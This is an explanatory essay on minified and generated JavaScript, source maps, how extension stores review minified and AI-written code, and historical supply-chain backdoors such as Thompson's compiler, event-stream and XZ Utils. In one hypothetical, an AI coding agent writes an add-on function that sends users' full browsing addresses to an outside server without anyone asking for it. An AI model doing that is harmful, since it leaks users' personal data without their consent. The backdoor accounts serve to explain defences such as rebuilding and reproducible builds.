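Web developers depend on generated code as much as Java programmers do, but with much weaker checks. Browsers don't verify types in the JavaScript they download, and none of the common tools that produce it comes with a proof of correctness. Developers still don't read most of the output. When something breaks, they can usually trace the problem back to readable code.

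### How the web came to run on generated code

Early web developers put their files straight on the web, according to web.dev's *What are source maps?*, so anyone could open a page's JavaScript and read it.

The wish for faster pages helped change this. In a test in *High Performance Web Sites* (O'Reilly, 2007), minifying a 377-kilobyte script cut its response time from 1,092 milliseconds to 761. Obfuscating it saved only 10 milliseconds more.

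Some developers also wanted to avoid writing JavaScript at all. Google Web Toolkit, which Google released in 2006, translated Java into JavaScript that was, by default, compact and very hard to read. The compiler for CoffeeScript, a small language from 2009, produced tidy JavaScript, so a team that tired of CoffeeScript could maintain the output instead. TypeScript's compiler, released in 2012, also produced tidy JavaScript.

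Babel, released in 2014, rewrote new JavaScript syntax as older syntax so that programmers could use the newest features before their visitors' browsers supported them. According to HTTP Archive (2022), a project that tracks how websites are built, such tools became more common after the arrival of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser.

Most large sites also use a bundler, which combines many files into a few. *Insecure Ingredients?* (Swierzy, Ohm and Meier, 2025) describes the usual steps. The bundler starts from the site's main file and finds every file that the main file depends on, directly or indirectly. It can then drop files that nothing uses and split off parts that the page can load later. Finally, it packs the rest together and minifies it. Much of a bundle may come from other people's packages, which the site's developers may never have read in any form.

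Ribaudo, one of Babel's maintainers, says in the talk *An introduction to Source Maps* that "JavaScript is a compiled programming language". But an article from the analyst firm RedMonk quotes David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, who complained in 2021 of "horrendously complicated transpiling pipelines". He argued that browsers had improved enough for developers to go back to shipping the code they wrote.

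### How common minified code is

For *Anything to Hide?* (2019), Skolka, Staicu and Pradel collected scripts from the 100,000 most popular websites and trained a neural network to recognise minified and obfuscated code. They found that 38.5 percent of 424,023 different scripts had been minified or obfuscated, but only 0.67 percent were obfuscated. Scripts from other companies' servers, such as advertising and shared libraries, were nearly twice as likely to be transformed in either way as a site's own.

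The true share was probably higher. The network missed some scripts that experienced developers recognised as transformed. The team also excluded every script over 40 kilobytes, about a fifth of those it downloaded, and these would have included large bundles. The figures are also old, and *OBsmith* (2025) notes that the tools have changed considerably since.

In HTTP Archive's *Page Weight*, 62 percent of desktop home pages and 63 percent of mobile ones passed a test for minified JavaScript in 2025. This suggests that minified code is now normal on the web, where 98.1 percent of pages request at least one JavaScript file. It doesn't show a rise from the earlier figure of 38.5 percent, which counted scripts instead of pages. A page can pass with a little unminified code, and one that fails may still contain plenty of minified code.

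### What a transpiler promises

A transpiler's makers promise that its output will behave like the source, with some exceptions that they usually document. The promise covers less than programmers sometimes assume, especially with TypeScript, whose types disappear before the program runs. Suppose the web shop's page gets its prices from a server:

```ts
const item = JSON.parse(reply);          // reply is text from the server
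const total = addTax(item.price, 0.2);
```

The TypeScript compiler can't check what the server will send, so it accepts `item.price` as any type. If the server sends the price as the text "10", the total becomes "102", as in plain JavaScript. Java keeps enough type information in its bytecode to catch a mix-up like this while the program runs. The JavaScript file keeps none, so careful programmers add their own checks wherever data comes in from outside.

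A team may also translate code without checking its types. The book Exploring JS describes a trend towards using a faster tool to remove the types and running TypeScript's own compiler only as a type checker during development. The faster tool will produce a file even from code full of type errors, so the team has to make sure somebody runs the checker.

Minifiers have riskier settings that are safe only if the program does nothing unusual. In an example from Swierzy and colleagues, such a setting shortens `1+Number(x)+2` to `3+ +x`. The two can give different results because computers round large numbers. If x is 10,000,000,000,000,000, the original gives a result ending in 2 and the short version gives one ending in 4.

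Skolka and colleagues tested whether minifiers and obfuscators preserve the behavior of JavaScript code. They took ten popular libraries with large test suites, ran them through the tools in many configurations, and repeated the tests on the output. About 70 percent of the minified versions and fewer than half of the obfuscated ones passed every test. Some tools had bugs, while others changed details that programs rarely depend on, such as the name of a function, which one library's tests checked.

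This result is less alarming than it sounds, because a version counted as incorrect if it failed even one of several thousand tests, and some of the configurations were ones a cautious team would avoid. Most developers also try out the minified site before releasing it, and millions of visitors then run it, which exposes the common errors, as wide use does for GCC. Babel's developers also run the shared test suite for JavaScript engines on its output, much as the US Navy tested COBOL compilers. The evidence that these tools work correctly is still weaker than for a good C compiler, so a team that minifies its code should run its tests on the minified version too.

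### How a source map works

A source map is a file that links positions in generated code to positions in the original. Joseph Schorr created the format for a Google debugging tool, and makers of browsers and build tools shared later versions informally for years. Ecma International's *Source map format specification* (2024) made the format an official standard, ECMA-426.

Most of a source map is one long string of short codes, called segments. Suppose a transpiler changes `const` to `var` for old browsers:

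```
const tax = price * rate;     // original
var tax = price * rate;       // generated
```

The segment for the name `tax` is `IAAM`. Each letter stands for a number, starting with A for 0, B for 1 and C for 2. The decoded value is half that number, rounded down, and it is negative if the number is odd.

| Letter | Number | Decoded | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 8 | +4 | 4 columns further along in the generated code |
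| A | 0 | 0 | same source file |
| A | 0 | 0 | same line of the source |
| M | 12 | +6 | 6 columns further along in the source |

All four values count from the previous segment, which here marks the start of the statement. The name `tax` comes four characters after the start of `var` and six after the start of `const`, so the segment is correct. Values above 15 need more than one letter, but storing differences keeps most values small. Ecma International's *Source map format specification* (2026), the current draft, reports that the compact encoding halved the size of maps in tests with Google Calendar.

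A segment may have a fifth value, which points to the original name of something the minifier renamed. A segment with only the first value marks generated code with no original, such as code the compiler added. Aircraft engineers must verify such code separately under DO-178C at Level A.

Now suppose another script passes `addTax` a price in JavaScript's format for very large whole numbers, which a program can't multiply by an ordinary number. The browser stops with an error at the multiplication sign, which is character 32 of line 1 in the minified file, `function addTax(n,a){return n+n*a}`. A position like that would be nearly useless in a real bundle, where line 1 might be half a million characters long.

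With a source map, the debugger does the following:

1. It decodes the segments for line 1 and finds the last one at or before character 32, which would normally be the one for the second `n`.
2. It reads off the source file, line and column, which lead to `price * rate` on line 3 of the TypeScript file.
3. It shows the programmer that line, and can use the fifth value to show that `n` was `price`.

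The code went through two tools here, so the minifier has to combine its own map with the TypeScript compiler's. This sometimes fails. Swierzy and colleagues found bundles inside other bundles, and no bundler at the time could merge their maps, so the inner map was lost. A map also has to match the exact build, or the debugger may show the wrong line.

Developers often keep their source maps private, because a map can contain the entire original source. In *JavaScript*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's yearly report, Amjad and Goel (2024) found that 19 percent of mobile pages pointed to a public source map, up from 14 percent in 2022. They found TypeScript and Babel on about 6 percent of sites each, but both are certainly more common, because they could be detected only through public maps. A company with private maps can still collect error reports from visitors' browsers and, on its own servers,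 translate the positions in them to places in the original source.

Source maps make it practical to leave minified code unread, because programmers can investigate faults in the source instead. They don't make the minified code more likely to be correct. Browsers ignore the map until someone opens the developer tools, and the format doesn't prove that the mapped source is what the minifier used.

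### Generated files in code review

Most teams don't store transpiled code alongside their source. They generate it whenever they build the program, so reviewers never see it. Some projects do store generated files, such as a library's minified version, and need a way to keep them from hiding the changes that people should read.

One way to mark generated code is to put a warning at the top of the file. In the programming language Go, this is a comment that begins "Code generated" and ends "DO NOT EDIT", in a fixed format that tools can recognise. GitHub, the website where many teams review code, hides changes to generated files until the reviewer clicks on them. It treats a JavaScript file as minified, and therefore as generated, if its lines average more than 110 characters. Teams can mark other files as generated in a settings file.

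Hiding changes to generated files is reasonable if the reviewer has read the change to the source and anyone can regenerate the output from it. Otherwise, somebody could edit the generated file directly and the reviewer might never notice. Attackers have used minified files in published packages to hide harmful code.

If reviewers skip generated files, a team can still guard against direct edits by having a server regenerate each file and reject the change when the result differs from the stored copy. This requires a fixed version of the generator that produces the same output every time.

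A team could mark its AI-written files as generated too, and GitHub would hide them. But if the server had an agent regenerate the files, the code would probably be different, so comparing the two versions would not show whether anyone had tampered with the first. As long as people or agents keep changing those files directly, they are source code by OpenSSF's definition, and hiding them from reviewers removes a check without replacing it.

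### Recovering readable code

Minified code has become much easier to read. A formatting tool restores the line breaks and indentation, leaving the original names as the main thing missing. JavaScript Obfuscator's *Minification vs Obfuscation* calls minified code practically reversible and says that AI tools are good at proposing names from context. The company sells obfuscation, so it has an interest in making this claim, but `addTax` supports it, since almost anyone could guess that `n` is a price and `a` a rate. Some browser-extension stores accept minified code but ban obfuscated code, partly because reviewers can still work through minified code.

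Language models are less dependable when they rewrite a whole program. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) reviews research in which models restored names well, including in machine code, but often produced programs that didn't compile or behaved differently from the original. It cites JsDeObsBench, a set of tests for recovering obfuscated JavaScript, on which models simplified the code but made syntax errors. These results come from models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

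A safer design limits what the model can change. *CASCADE* (2025) describes a Google deobfuscator that uses a language model to recognise an obfuscator's patterns, then rewrites the code with conventional compiler techniques. The same division works for renaming. If the model only suggests names and an ordinary tool applies them, a bad suggestion can mislead the reader but can't change what the program does.

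Sometimes nobody needs to decipher the code, because a readable copy already exists. Swierzy and colleagues built a tool called Aletheia that works out which version of a package a bundle contains, using a method designed to detect copied programming homework. It ignores names and compares the structure of the code with that of known packages. Given a list of packages to look for, it identified the exact version in 82 percent of cases on real websites. A reader can then look up the package's published source.

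Recovered code has limits as evidence. A plausible but wrong name may be worse than `n`, as with the spacecraft code that stored a speed in `sin_theta`. If a deleted comment explained why the shop rounds its prices a certain way, no tool can recover that reason unless it is clear from the code. Still, someone who suspects a minified file can now investigate it in hours, when it might once have taken weeks. AI-written code has the advantage that it normally comes with names and comments. Teams that leave it unread usually do so because there is too much of it.

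### What would a source map for AI-written code look like?

When a line of AI-written code causes trouble, the programmer may want to know what someone asked the agent for and why it chose this answer. Programmers usually trace a line's history with git blame, which shows who last changed it and when. As Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, git blame can't show whether a person or an AI wrote it.

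Several companies are trying to fill this gap. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the maker of an AI code editor, defines a common format for recording which code a model wrote, which model it was and which conversation led to it. Cognition (2026), which makes a coding agent, explains that the record links to the conversation instead of including it. This keeps records short and helps keep personal information out of them, but a record loses most of its value if the hosting company deletes the conversation.

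Another tool, Git AI, records more detail. In *Shipping Message-level Attribution*, Cunniffe says the tool at first recorded only the agent and model, then began saving whole sessions. It now connects each AI-written line to the user's message, the model's reasoning and the actions that produced it. Practice is still unsettled. In a note also titled *Agent Trace* (2026), one developer welcomes the draft but observes that it doesn't specify where to keep the records or how to use them. The developer simply has an agent attach a transcript of each session to the changes it proposes.

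Like source maps, these records link a position in the code to something that came before it. But unlike the source code that a source map leads to, a conversation usually doesn't determine what the program does. For the web shop, a record might link `return price + tax` to the message "add sales tax to the prices". The programmer would learn why the line exists, but not whether prices should be in whole cents, because nobody mentioned it. The team also couldn't throw the code away and expect to get it back by replaying the session.

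Links from written requirements to code would be more useful for this purpose, and aircraft engineers already have to maintain them. The shop could number its requirements and have the agent label each function with the ones it serves. An unlabeled function would stand out as something nobody requested, much like a source map segment with only one value. If someone had written down the rule about whole cents, it would stand out as a requirement with no code. An agent can attach the wrong label, though, so each requirement should also have a test. If `addTax` doesn't round, the test for whole cents will fail even if the function is labeled with that requirement.

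## How extension stores review minified and AI-written code

Browser extensions are small programs, mostly in JavaScript, that add features to a browser. Many can read and change the pages a user visits, so a malicious one can steal passwords or alter a bank's website. The stores that distribute extensions therefore check code from people they don't know. Much of that code is minified, and language models write a growing share of it. Each store has had to decide which form of the code its reviewers need to see.

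### How Mozilla matches an add-on to its source

Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* allow Firefox extensions, which Mozilla calls add-ons, to contain "transpiled, minified or otherwise machine-generated code". Authors who include such code must supply the source from before any of those steps and explain how to repeat them. The rule also covers add-ons distributed outside Mozilla's store.

Suppose the web shop makes an add-on that shows prices with tax on its suppliers' websites. A programmer writes it in TypeScript, and Terser minifies the result. According to Mozilla's *Source code submission*, the shop has to send more than the finished add-on:

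- the TypeScript files;
- a README file that names the operating system and the version of each tool, with every command needed to build the add-on;
- the build script, if there is one;
- a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package that the build downloads.

The reviewer runs the commands and uses a comparison tool to check that the result is identical to the finished add-on. Without the lockfile, the reviewer might download a newer version of Terser that shortens the code slightly differently, and the add-on would fail even if the developer had submitted the correct source code. If the developer doesn't describe the system used to build the add-on, the reviewer uses a standard one, currently a particular release of Ubuntu with fixed versions of Node.js and its package manager.

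Mozilla requires that tools that minify or combine files be open source and that the reviewer be able to run them locally. It doesn't accept a minifier that runs only on a website, because the reviewer couldn't be certain that the source and minified code matched.

Reviewers rebuild add-ons from source because an author could submit harmless source and hide a backdoor in the minified file. For example, the TypeScript might only multiply prices by tax rates, while the file that users install also copies their passwords to a stranger. A reviewer who read only the TypeScript would approve the add-on. Rebuilding exposes the backdoor because the harmless source produces a file without the extra code.

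If S is the source, B the build and P the add-on that the author uploaded, the comparison establishes that

$$B(S) = P$$

The comparison shows where the minified file came from, but not that the minifier preserved the program's behavior. If Terser had a bug that changed what the program does, the bug would appear in both copies and they would still match.

A matching rebuild doesn't show that the source is harmless, so somebody still has to read it. Mozilla's older post *How to get a quicker review for add-ons with source code attached* lists reading the source as a separate step after the comparison. Rebuilding lets the reviewer read the TypeScript, with its names and comments, and apply the conclusions to the minified file.

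The method only works if the build gives the same output each time, and some developers resent the work this takes. In a forum thread titled *Firefox Add-on review process is wrong and Firefox is a lost cause*, one complained that the web framework Nuxt generates random file names and that the bundler webpack splits code in ways that make comparison impossible. Another participant asked how else Mozilla could verify the source, and pointed out that developers can configure webpack to give repeatable output.

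Only a small percentage of each day's add-on submissions go into the queue for manual review, according to Mozilla's *Important update*, a forum post from mid-2026. Reviewers can also examine an add-on after users have installed it. In *Awaiting review. 7 days until disabling of signed released versions*, a developer quotes a notice from Mozilla, which had chosen to review the extension Harmonic Security and found machine-generated code with no source attached.

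Belfiore (2026), in *Firefox : le store devient lui aussi la cible d'extensions malveillantes*, reported that the security company Socket had found 77 malicious add-ons in Mozilla's store, and that they could pass the store's checks and change after publication. Such changes are a particular problem for review because even a careful reading covers only the version that the reviewer saw.

### Minified and obfuscated code

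Mozilla allows minified code but bans obfuscated code, and distinguishes the two by their purpose. Its guidelines illustrate the difference with a few lines of code that show a user's favourite colour. One step creates a box on the page, and the two versions of that step look like this:

```js
d.createElement("div")                        // minified: allowed
document[_0x1dab('0x1')](_0x1dab('0x2'))      // obfuscated: banned
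```

In the minified version, `d` stands for `document`, and a reader who knows JavaScript can still see what the line does. The obfuscated version fetches the words `createElement` and `div` from a numbered list elsewhere in the file. The list stores each letter as a numeric code, so `div` appears as `\x64\x69\x76`.

A reviewer can't observe an author's purpose, so in practice reviewers probably base the decision on techniques like these. Mozilla also bans using outside data files to hide what an add-on does. Otherwise an author could keep the suspicious logic on a server and submit code that looked harmless.

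Rebuilding would also work on obfuscated code. The older Mozilla post lists obfuscators among the tools that reviewers ran, so Mozilla evidently once accepted obfuscated add-ons if the source came with them. The present ban probably helps people outside Mozilla, such as security researchers at Socket, who have to work from the published files because only a small group of reviewers can see the source that authors submit.

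Mozilla allows minification but doesn't recommend it. The browser loads an add-on from the user's disk instead of downloading it for each use, as it would a web page, so smaller files save little time.

### Chrome's rule

Google banned obfuscated code from the Chrome Web Store in October 2018. *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by Default* (Wagner, 2018) reported that over 70 percent of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions Google blocked contained obfuscated code. Wagner argued that obfuscation mainly hides what a program does and makes reviews much harder. It also protects trade secrets poorly, since anyone determined enough can reverse-engineer a program that runs on their own computer.

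The figure doesn't mean that 70 percent of obfuscated extensions were malicious. Google didn't say how many honest extensions used obfuscation, so it's hard to tell how many developers the ban inconvenienced. Skolka and colleagues found hardly any obfuscated scripts on popular websites. Websites differ from extensions, but the gap between hardly any and 70 percent is large enough to suggest that obfuscation was a useful warning sign.

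Google continued to allow minification because it makes files smaller and minified code is much easier to review than obfuscated code. The Register (2018) called minification a form of obfuscation, though not one generally meant to disguise code. Google's *Code Readability Requirements* still prohibit obfuscation, including in code that an extension fetches from elsewhere, and allow minification, including combining several files into one.

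Those requirements don't ask for the original source. The developer who complained about Mozilla's comparisons preferred Chrome's store partly for this reason. A reviewer who examines the minified file is reading the code users will run, so the reviewer doesn't need to rebuild anything and an author can't show one program and ship another. But the reviewer has to work without comments or meaningful names, which is easy enough for `addTax` and much harder for a bundle of several thousand functions.

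### GNOME's rule

GNOME is a desktop interface for Linux, and its extensions, also written in JavaScript, change how it looks or works. GNOME's guidelines forbid minified and obfuscated code, and authors who write in TypeScript must transpile it to well-formatted JavaScript.

The TypeScript compiler's version of the shop's `addTax` function would meet this standard, but Terser's would not. GNOME's reviewers can therefore read the same program that users will run, without having to rebuild it as Mozilla's do or work without the original names as Chrome's do. Developers lose little by leaving their code unminified, because desktop extensions, like Firefox add-ons, load from the user's disk.

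Even when code is readable, GNOME's reviewers look for malicious code and security risks, not ordinary bugs, and they may approve an extension that doesn't work properly. If the shop's extension rounded prices wrongly, a reviewer might not notice, or might notice and still approve it.

### More code than reviewers can read

In 2026 every one of these stores struggled with the number of submissions. Mozilla's mid-year post reported up to four times as many new add-ons and versions as before. The new versions also had more files and lines to read, and more of the authors had little coding skill. Mozilla's reviewers were working about as fast as they had previously, but the wait for a manual review ranged from three days to three weeks and sometimes reached five.

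Google had the same problem. In April, Benz (2026), in *PSA*, told Chrome developers that a surge of new extensions was delaying reviews, and asked them to remove unused code and files, which slow reviewers down. Several developers replied that their urgent fixes were stuck behind newcomers' extensions. One, whose extension had 600,000 users, had waited a week for Google to approve a fix for a serious bug. Users keep running the faulty version while a fix waits for review, a drawback of reading code before release that is easy to overlook.

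AI coding tools are probably the main reason for the increase. Microsoft (2026), which runs a store for its Edge browser, attributed the growth to the rapid adoption of AI-assisted coding. Google didn't name a cause in its announcements, but developers in the April discussion blamed AI. Mozilla's remark about authors with little coding skill also suggests that AI tools played a part. None of the three companies published a count of AI-written extensions.

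The companies mostly responded by automating checks that don't require anyone to understand the program. According to Mozilla's *Help our source code review process*, its store now tries to rebuild each add-on automatically and compare the result with the submitted version. If the two match, the submission can move through review much faster. At first this covered only projects that describe their build in a `package.json` file, a standard format for JavaScript projects. Developers can add a `build-for-amo` command to specify how to build the add-on, instead of leaving the build method to be inferred.

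Microsoft automated many of its repeatable checks so that reviewers could spend more time on cases that need judgment. In August, Google began automatically testing whether each extension installs and limited how many extensions a developer can publish. The default limit is two, but developers can ask for more, and those who had already published more can keep them (Bay, 2026, *Chrome Web Store updates*). Bay said that other changes had brought Chrome's reviews back to their expected level.

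Automating the rebuild makes sense because comparing two files needs no judgment. It also removes one of the slower parts of a reviewer's work. But it doesn't reduce the amount of source code to review, and AI has made that amount grow much faster than the number of reviewers.

A Mozilla employee described experimenting with AI to check add-ons against the store's policies, and said it had sometimes rejected add-ons that complied and passed ones that didn't. The employee was replying to *You should make a "How to make an extension" video*, in which Ano_ano, a new "vibe coder" (someone who has AI write their programs), asked Mozilla for help. The trial was informal, and the employee didn't say how often the AI was wrong or which model was used.

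### GNOME asks authors to explain their code

GNOME's reviewers read every submission, so the increase added a lot to their work. In a December 2025 post for GNOME, the reviewer Javad Rahmatzadeh wrote that some days involved more than six hours of work and over 15,000 lines of code. That is about 40 lines a minute, without subtracting the time spent answering developers' questions. At that speed a reviewer can look for suspicious patterns and common mistakes, but probably can't follow how each program works.

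Rahmatzadeh had noticed many submissions with pointless code, and their authors said that it came from AI. The typical example concerns `destroy`, a function that cleans up an object when the extension no longer needs it. The extension has to call the standard version, which always exists. One line is enough:

```js
super.destroy();
```

AI-written extensions often had something like this instead:

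```js
try {
    if (typeof super.destroy === 'function') {
        super.destroy();
    }
} catch (e) {
    console.warn(`${e.message}`);
}
```

The extra lines check that the function exists and catch any error it might cause. They do no obvious harm, but a reviewer has to read them and decide whether there was a reason for them. Rahmatzadeh also worried that other authors would copy such habits from published extensions.

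GNOME therefore added a rule headed "Extensions must not be AI-generated". According to the text quoted in WLUG's *New Rule Forbids GNOME Shell Extensions Made Using AI-Generated Code*, developers may still use AI to learn or to complete code, but should be able to "justify and explain the code they submit, within reason". Reviewers will reject submissions with large amounts of unnecessary code, inconsistent style, calls to functions that don't exist, or comments that are instructions to a language model.

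Notebookcheck called this a blanket ban, then noted that it doesn't ban all AI code. The rule is easier to enforce against careless code than against AI-written code as such. When a reader suggested labels for AI-assisted extensions, Rahmatzadeh replied that the signs of AI use might be easy to spot now but could disappear as models improve. An author who used a model to write a tidy extension and then studied the code until they could explain it would probably pass review.

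Borisov reports in *GNOME Will Reject Shell Extensions With AI-Generated Code* that GNOME's reviewers sometimes asked developers to explain their code and got AI-generated replies. A fluent answer used to be reasonable evidence that the developer understood the program, but it may no longer be, because a model could have written it.

Extensions with the same faults were still arriving that summer, as It's FOSS reported in August in *AI Slop Keeps Flooding GNOME Extensions*. On 27 July 2026, Rahmatzadeh had addressed the models directly in *An Open Letter to AI for Generating GNOME Shell Extensions*. The letter contained instructions that companies' web crawlers might collect and that developers could give to their coding agents. These instructions are now part of GNOME's official advice.

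GNOME currently advises models to leave out needless checks and write for a single version of the desktop. Much of its other advice is meant to make code easy to review. Each extension has a function that switches it on and another that switches it off, and the second must undo everything the first did. Models should put the two next to each other so that a reviewer can compare them without searching. They should also put the code that stops a timer beside the code that starts it, keep lines under 200 characters and split very large files, which can freeze the review page.

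Java compilers give the bytecode verifier similar help by recording types. The verifier rejects any program whose recorded types are wrong, whereas a tidy layout only helps a person who is reading carefully.

GNOME also wants models to begin each generated extension with a comment that it is for personal use and that the user should not upload it unless they understand JavaScript and can maintain the code. This is more permissive than the heading of the December rule, since it would allow a generated extension with a competent maintainer. It also makes the reason for the requirement clearer. Anyone who publishes an extension commits to maintaining it, and someone who can't read the code will struggle to repair it when a new version of the desktop breaks it.

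Google has been more welcoming. Its *Build extensions with coding agents* offers developers ready-made instructions for their agents, along with tools that let an agent test an extension in Chrome.

GNOME's guidance doesn't seem to have solved its problem. In October, Rahmatzadeh (2026) appealed for help in *Call for Volunteers to Help GNOME Extensions Team*. Langner (2026), in *GNOME sucht Freiwillige für das Extensions-Team*, described reviews as suffocating under AI submissions. The team wanted more reviewers, donations and people to work on Shexli, a program that checks extensions for common faults.

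### An add-on written from a prompt

Suppose now that nobody at the web shop writes code. An employee tells a coding agent, "Make a Firefox add-on that shows prices with the right sales tax for the shop I'm visiting." The agent writes several JavaScript files, a bundler combines and minifies them, and Mozilla then asks for the source.

Taken literally, Mozilla's policy could count the prompt as the source code, since the agent generated the JavaScript from it. But the prompt can't meet the requirement that reviewers be able to reproduce the same files, because the agent would almost certainly write different ones the second time. Many models are also available only through a company's servers, so they would not meet Mozilla's requirement that tools be open source and run locally.

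If the shop avoided those problems by using a model that anyone can download, with settings that make its output repeatable, the files might match, but the prompt would still be the wrong thing to review. A reviewer looking for malicious code needs to see how the add-on finds the tax rate, what it stores and which servers it contacts. The prompt doesn't include those details because the model supplied them.

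So the reviewer has to treat the agent's JavaScript as the source, even though Mozilla's rules don't mention prompts. This also fits the usual definition of source code, as long as the shop or its agent makes later changes in those files. The shop would submit the agent's files with build instructions, and the reviewer would rebuild the minified add-on from them. The reviewer would have nothing to rebuild if the add-on contained the agent's files unchanged.

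One of the files might contain this function:

```js
async function getRate() {
  const page = encodeURIComponent(location.href);   // address of the current page
  const reply = await fetch("https://rates.example/?page=" + page);
  return Number(await reply.text());
}
```

The function successfully gets the tax rate from a server and converts it to a number, but its request includes the full address of the page the user is visiting, which may contain search terms or an order number. Mozilla treats browsing activity as personal data, so an add-on must get the user's explicit consent before sending it, and may send it only for the add-on's main purpose. Looking up a tax rate requires the country at most. The employee didn't ask for the address to be sent and doesn't know that it is.

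The rebuilt file would match the uploaded one, and both would contain the same request to the same server. Under Mozilla's newer system, that match could even speed up the add-on's review. The match correctly rules out a backdoor that appears only in the minified file, but this fault is in the source, where the agent put it without intending to deceive.

Reviewers used to learn a little more from the comparison than they do now. When a person had written the source, a match showed that the add-on came from code that at least its author had presumably read. If an agent wrote the source, the reviewer may be the first person to read it, and Mozilla sends only a small share of submissions to a reviewer. An automated scan might flag the request to an outside server, but many legitimate add-ons make such requests, and deciding whether this one needs the full address requires some understanding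 of what the add-on is for.

It would help if the reviewer asked a question like the ones GNOME's reviewers ask, such as why `getRate` sends the whole address. An employee who had read the function would either have a reason or realise the mistake. An employee who hadn't could pass the question to the agent, which might well explain the line correctly and offer to fix it. That would solve the immediate problem, but the reviewer still wouldn't know whether anyone at the shop would notice a similar line in the next version.

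## Tampering hidden in code that nobody read

The fault in `getRate` was accidental, and a reviewer could find it in the source. Someone who wants to hide a change can put it in a form of the program that people run but don't read. Mozilla rebuilds add-ons from source to catch this. But if the compiler used for the rebuild has been tampered with, it can add the hidden change again each time.

### Thompson's compiler

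The best-known account of this problem is Ken Thompson's prize lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, started with the fact that a C compiler is often written in C itself, so each new version has to be compiled by an existing compiler, usually an older version of the same one.

In C, `\v` stands for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. To add it to a compiler that doesn't support it yet, a programmer writes a line in the compiler's source that defines `\v` as 11, then compiles the compiler. The programmer can then change the line to define `\v` as `\v`. This circular definition works because the compiled compiler already contains the number 11 and copies it into every later version, even though the number no longer appears in the source.

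Thompson used the same effect to hide a change with two parts. When the altered compiler compiled Unix's login program, it added code that accepted a second password, known to Thompson, for any user. When it compiled its own source, it added both parts to the new compiler. Once he had a compiled copy, Thompson could delete the change from the source. Anyone who then used that copy to recompile the compiler got another altered compiler, and anyone who used it to recompile the login program got one that accepted the second password. Reading the source of both programs would not have revealed the change.

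Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He used a compiler as his example, but noted that the same attack would work in an assembler or even a processor's built-in code. CompCert's proof doesn't remove the danger, because somebody could tamper with the OCaml compiler that turns CompCert into machine code.

Thompson had built the attack by June 1975, according to research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a blog post that includes the original code. It came to 99 lines and a short script. He arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the altered compiler. The group noticed that the compiler grew slightly each time it compiled itself, because of a bug in Thompson's code, and eventually broke the part that copied itself. Thompson said they never found out what it was.

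### XcodeGhost, event-stream and XZ Utils

Later attackers have mostly used simpler methods. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* describes how, in 2015, attackers added a malicious object file to copies of the installer for Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone apps, and put them on a Chinese file-sharing service. Many developers in China used these copies because they downloaded faster than Apple's. The developers' source code was clean, but their finished apps contained extra code designed to collect details such as the device's name and type. Chinese developers reported the problem on the social network Weibo, and researchers at Alibaba analysed the malware and named it XcodeGhost.

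Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack* cites internal Apple emails, made public in a later court case, and reports that 128 million customers had downloaded more than 2,500 affected apps, including WeChat. Apple said it had no evidence that anyone had used the code to do harm. Unlike Thompson's attack, XcodeGhost did not copy itself, so a developer could remove it by installing Apple's own copy of Xcode and rebuilding the app.

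In the event-stream case, the harmful code was hidden in minified JavaScript. Event-stream was a popular package on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. A newcomer contributed useful changes, gained the original author's trust and took over the project, according to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*. In September 2018 the new maintainer made event-stream depend on an obscure package called flatmap-stream. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* dates the harmful version of flatmap-stream to 5 October. Its minified file contained code missing from the readable version, and the files on GitHub looked harmless. The hidden code was meant to steal from users of a particular bitcoin wallet.

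By then the maintainer had removed flatmap-stream from the newest version of event-stream, so a developer who inspected that version would not have found the harmful code. Projects that stayed on the previous version fetched it automatically.

The attack was discovered because the hidden code called an outdated decryption function, which made newer versions of Node.js print a warning. A developer traced the warning to flatmap-stream. npm removed the package on 26 November, more than seven weeks after the harmful version appeared. Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream* (2018) counted nearly 8 million downloads of flatmap-stream. That figure overstates the harm, since it includes downloads from before 5 October and the code had only one target.

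XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. Over more than two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases with a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Part of the backdoor was disguised as test data in the project's repository, where developers keep the source and its history. But the script that activated it was only in the release archive, the packaged source that Linux distributors download. Such archives often contain generated build scripts that aren't in the repository, so an extra one attracted no attention.

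Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He investigated, and published his findings on 29 March. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and several other Linux distributions, but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run.

Thompson's tampered compiler grew in size, the malicious code in event-stream triggered a warning, and the XZ backdoor slowed down logins. Each attacker had made a technical mistake, and someone was curious enough to investigate. Wide use therefore helped to expose these attacks, as it does accidental compiler errors. But a more careful attacker can test for such side effects and remove them, so catching one requires a method that doesn't depend on luck.

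### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. People who don't trust one another can then build a program separately and compare the results. If an attacker has tampered with one of their computers, its output will differ from the others'.

Many builds fail this test because a tool writes the current time, or the name of the folder where it ran, into the finished file. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, lists these as the most common causes. Levsen has worked since 2014 on making Debian, a form of Linux, reproducible. Debian records the environment in which it builds each package, and a rebuilding service uses that record to repeat the build and compare the result with the file that Debian distributes.

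In May 2026 the service had reproduced these shares of packages:

| Debian version | Packages for ordinary PCs | Packages that run on any processor |
|---|---|---|
| trixie (current release) | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| forky (next release) | 97.2% | 98.3% |

That month, Debian's release team started blocking new packages that don't build reproducibly and updates that make a reproducible package stop doing so, as Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team*. In a follow-up, Gevers (2026) said maintainers could ask for exceptions. Another Debian service runs a harder test by deliberately varying the conditions of each build, but Gevers argued that users mainly need to know whether somebody can reproduce the files they install.

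The figures come from one service, and Levsen asked listeners whether they wanted to put all their trust in him. Five or six such services existed for Debian at the time. The comparison becomes more convincing as more people run their own services, because an attacker would have to tamper with all of them.

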